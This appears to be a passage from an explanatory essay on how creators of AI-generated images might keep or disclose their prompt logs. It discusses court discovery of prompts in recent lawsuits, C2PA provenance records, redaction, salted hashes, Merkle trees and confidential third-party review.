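Feng, the designer of the butterfly-shaped chairs, published her prompts, and companies used them to make similar products. The Shanghai ruling on prompts suggests that copyright may not prevent this kind of copying if a prompt is just a list of styles and features. Trade-secret law may help, because it can protect information that is valuable to a business while competitors don't know it. But the owner has to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and embedding the prompt in every copy of a poster would disclose it.

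An illustrator who has spent months finding the words and settings for a recognisable style could quickly lose work if her clients could run the prompt themselves. But her prompts may already be less secret than she thinks. Midjourney's terms of service make prompts and outputs public by default, and subscribers need its "stealth mode" to generate pictures privately. Other people can also show a finished picture to an AI model and ask for a prompt that would produce something similar.

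For version B, the sketch may need more protection than the prompts. A competitor with only the prompts could reproduce the flat colours and empty sky but probably not the composition.

### Abandoned ideas

A full log shows what the designer tried and gave up. Her forty prompts might include an idea that she wants to save for another client, or an imitation of a living painter that she dropped after one attempt. A critic could use the discarded imitation to argue that the finished poster was derivative, even if the poster kept nothing from it.

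Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which they accuse of copying their characters. To prepare the case, the studios' side entered prompts into Midjourney and put some of the resulting pictures in the complaints. The two sides have since fought over the prompts the studios abandoned. Midjourney used discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can require evidence from the other, to demand every prompt and output the studios' side had tried, along with documents about the studios' own use of generative AI.

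On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin refused most of the disclosure Midjourney wanted from the studios (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). The studios had agreed to hand over the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints and the outputs that appeared beside those pictures. Richlin let them withhold the unused prompts because these would reveal their lawyers' thinking. He limited the documents about the studios' own AI use mainly to those about images and video intended for consumers, so most material about internal tools stayed private.

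Midjourney argued that the studios had given up this protection by using a service with public prompts. Richlin disagreed, but his order does not stop Midjourney from searching its own records for the studios' prompts.

The protection covers preparation for a lawsuit, so it wouldn't cover prompts that a designer wrote to make a poster. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how hard it was to get the model to produce an infringing picture. A judge in another case considered the number of attempts relevant, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (2026).

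In that case, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, music publishers handed over about 4,659 records of prompts and outputs to support their claims. The judge found that by relying on these records, they had given up at least some of their protection for related material. If the lighthouse designer used two well-chosen prompts to prove her control, she could expect her opponent to ask for the other thirty-eight.

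Part of the Midjourney order may still change. At a hearing on 17 August, a more senior judge questioned whether the studios should disclose more about their development of AI, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026).

### What the file contains and what the company keeps

A C2PA record contains the prompt only if the generator's developer adds it, while open tools such as ComfyUI save it in the file unless the user turns this off. A company's servers can hold far more than the file. Midjourney stores each request and its results as a "job". Twigger, in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, a podcast about electronic evidence, lists the fields that the company has agreed to produce for the studios' lawsuit. They include:

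- the full prompt and command
- the user's ID and subscription plan
- the date and the resulting pictures
- the address of any source image
- the "parent job" from which the current one developed
- flags that show whether Midjourney hid or moderated the result.

The parent job can be used to follow a subscriber's revisions from one picture to the next. If the lighthouse designer had used Midjourney, its database might have recorded her process better than anything she had kept herself.

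OpenAI kept tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations as a normal part of its business. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". Keeping less data would protect most users, but it would hurt a designer who later needed the company's copy of her conversations to support her own.

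### Users' logs as evidence

ChatGPT users' conversations became evidence in a copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The news organisations later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million with personal information removed.

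In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. The court ordered it to produce all of them, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. Even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant, because OpenAI argued that its use of the articles was fair use, an exception to copyright.

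The judges considered users' privacy but thought three safeguards protected it sufficiently: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs. The district judge also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. OpenAI says it complied and used access controls to prevent the newspaper from copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant.

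Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. The illness and the village mentioned in the memorial card request could still identify the family. The people who wrote the conversations also had no part in the lawsuit.

The studios and Midjourney agreed on a narrower method in August 2026. For each character or group of characters, Midjourney searches its private jobs for matching keywords and produces a random sample of 385, or all of them if there are fewer. That size comes from the usual formula for estimating a percentage to within 5 points, with 95% confidence:

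```
n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.16, rounded up to 385
```

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the proportion that needs the largest sample. For a large collection, the required sample size hardly depends on the number of jobs.

Midjourney also has to show that it didn't choose a convenient sample. It computes a hash of every matching job's ID and hands over the jobs with the 385 lowest hashes. It then gives the studios a list of all the matching IDs and hashes, without the prompts, so they can repeat the selection.

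This protects private prompts better than handing over the whole collection, but Midjourney's stealth mode doesn't keep them out of court. The company can redact details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. It has to report every prompt from public jobs that match the keywords, not just a sample.

### Leaving prompts out or summarising them

The designer can avoid most of the risks of publishing her prompts by leaving them out of the file. Version B's record could still show her retouching and, if she wished, her sketch. But she would need to keep the prompts, or she could end up like Jason Allen, who refused to reveal his prompts, so the Copyright Office couldn't compare them with his picture.

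An incomplete record might also make people trust a creator's work less. Kaye and Dixon observe that systems built on C2PA may treat a file as less trustworthy if it has no C2PA data, and Paquin imagines platforms giving priority to files with a verified origin. If platforms treated missing prompts the same way, creators could in theory still choose to withhold them, but their files would be trusted less or given lower priority.

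A summary category such as `prompt_guided` wouldn't reveal the nurse or the memorial card, but it would fit versions A and B equally well. A sentence such as "hand-drawn composition, developed through forty prompts" would distinguish the two versions without revealing much, though viewers would have to trust the designer's account.

### Redaction

If a generator has already embedded a prompt, another program can remove it:

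1. The program deletes the assertion that contains the prompt.
2. It adds a new manifest that lists the deletion. If the picture hasn't changed, C2PA calls this an update manifest.
3. It signs the new manifest and leaves the generator's signature in place.

If someone removes an assertion, the generator's signature remains valid because it covers a list of hashes, not the full text of each assertion. Viewers can see the removal and can still check the rest of the record.

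Redaction doesn't affect copies that people downloaded earlier, and it can fail if a full manifest is available elsewhere. C2PA's implementation guidance suggests that a creator might keep a detailed manifest for internal use and publish a redacted one. But a watermark in the public picture can lead software to a stored manifest, and a careless operator of the manifest store might return the detailed version. C2PA therefore recommends that operators let creators redact or remove stored manifests, or decide which ones the public can search.

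The deleted prompt's hash also remains in the signed list, and perhaps in the ingredient that referred to the prompt. The hash can't be reversed to recover the text, but anyone can test a guessed prompt by computing its hash and seeing whether it matches.

### Publishing a hash of a private log

The designer can keep her log private and still show later that she hasn't changed it. She includes only the log's hash in the signed manifest, which C2PA already allows. If she shows someone the log next year, that person can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the one in the manifest.

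This works badly for short prompts because they are easy to guess. Suppose someone suspects that a prompt consists of the word "lighthouse", a place, a time of day and a style. With 1,000 possibilities for each of the last three, there are a billion prompts to try. A good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so it might find the right prompt almost immediately. Guessing could also expose the nurse, if the hospital had a short list of suspects and guessed how the reporter had phrased the request.

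The remedy is to add a secret random value, often called a salt, before computing the hash. For each prompt *i*:

```
r_i = a new random value of 128 bits
c_i = H( r_i, prompt_i, settings_i, picture_i )
```

The result, c_i, goes in the manifest. Someone guessing the prompt would now also need the right random value, out of 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. At ten billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10²¹ years, even for someone who already knew the prompt, the settings and the picture.

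Each prompt needs its own random value. If all forty shared one, the designer would have to reveal it when she disclosed the first prompt, and the reader could then start guessing the others.

A matching hash proves only that the log hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. As with any prompt log, a chatbot could have written the prompts, and the designer could have left out the failures. The evidence is stronger if the generator computes each hash as it makes the picture, because the generator's maker can then vouch for the list as an observed claim. The designer also has to keep the log and the random values safe, since changing one comma in a prompt would produce a different hash.

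### Encryption and selective disclosure

A company can also encrypt the log and store it in the file, so that only someone with the key can read it. C2PA's guidance describes how to do this by creating a custom type of assertion, which the company can name in a way that hides what kind of information is inside. The designer has the log as long as she keeps the file and the key, and she can give the key to a court. But anyone who obtains the key can read the log in every copy of the poster, including copies that she can't recall or redact.

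Selective disclosure lets her reveal some entries and withhold others. With a separate hash for each prompt, she could show the two prompts that moved the tower and lowered the horizon, together with their random values, settings and pictures. A reader could check both against the manifest without seeing the other thirty-eight. The forty hashes would take up only 1,280 bytes with SHA-256, a common hash function.

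For much longer logs, a program can combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With 1,000 prompts, the designer could prove that one belonged to the log by disclosing that prompt and ten hashes.

Disclosing only some prompts is weak evidence because the creator chooses which ones to show. Two successful corrections could come from a careful process or from thirty-eight failures and two lucky results. She could meet this objection by letting the person reviewing her prompts choose some of them, although that might expose the ideas she wanted to protect.

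### Review by a trusted third party

A professional body or an independent expert could read the log in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The reviewer would recompute the forty hashes, compare the prompts with the pictures, and sign a statement such as "at least twelve prompts made specific changes that appear in the final poster". Viewers would learn more than from a category, and competitors wouldn't see the prompts.

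The reviewer would still see everything, including any personal data, and might leak it or receive a court order to produce it. Viewers would also have to trust the reviewer's judgment about what counts as a specific change. An expert's fee might be reasonable in a dispute over a film but hardly for an ordinary poster, so most creators would probably use a reviewer only after someone challenged them.

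### Version B for a viewer, a registrar and a court

Suppose the generator records a salted hash for each of the designer's forty prompts, and the signed file has a trusted time-stamp. She keeps the full log privately. She could then disclose different amounts to different people:

| | What she discloses | What they can verify | What they can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | The public record, with the AI code, the repainted area and forty hashes | Nobody has changed the record since signing, and the list of hashes existed by that date | What the prompts asked for |
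| Registrar | A short description and, if the examiner has questions, her sketch, two prompts and the pictures before and after each | The two entries match their hashes, and the tower and horizon moved as she asked | Whether the other prompts worked equally well |
| Court | All forty entries, under an order that limits who can read them | Every entry matches its hash and the generator company's copy | Whether she thought of the words herself |

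The viewer gets the least evidence but usually needs it least. The registrar normally needs only the short description, so the two prompts would be needed only if an application were disputed. A court has the strongest reason to see the whole log and is best able to control what happens to it afterwards.

None of these methods hides the prompts from the company that runs the generator. To keep them from the company too, the designer could run an open model on her own computer and turn off the setting that saves prompts in the picture. No company would then have a log that others could demand, but she would also have no independent copy to confirm her own record.
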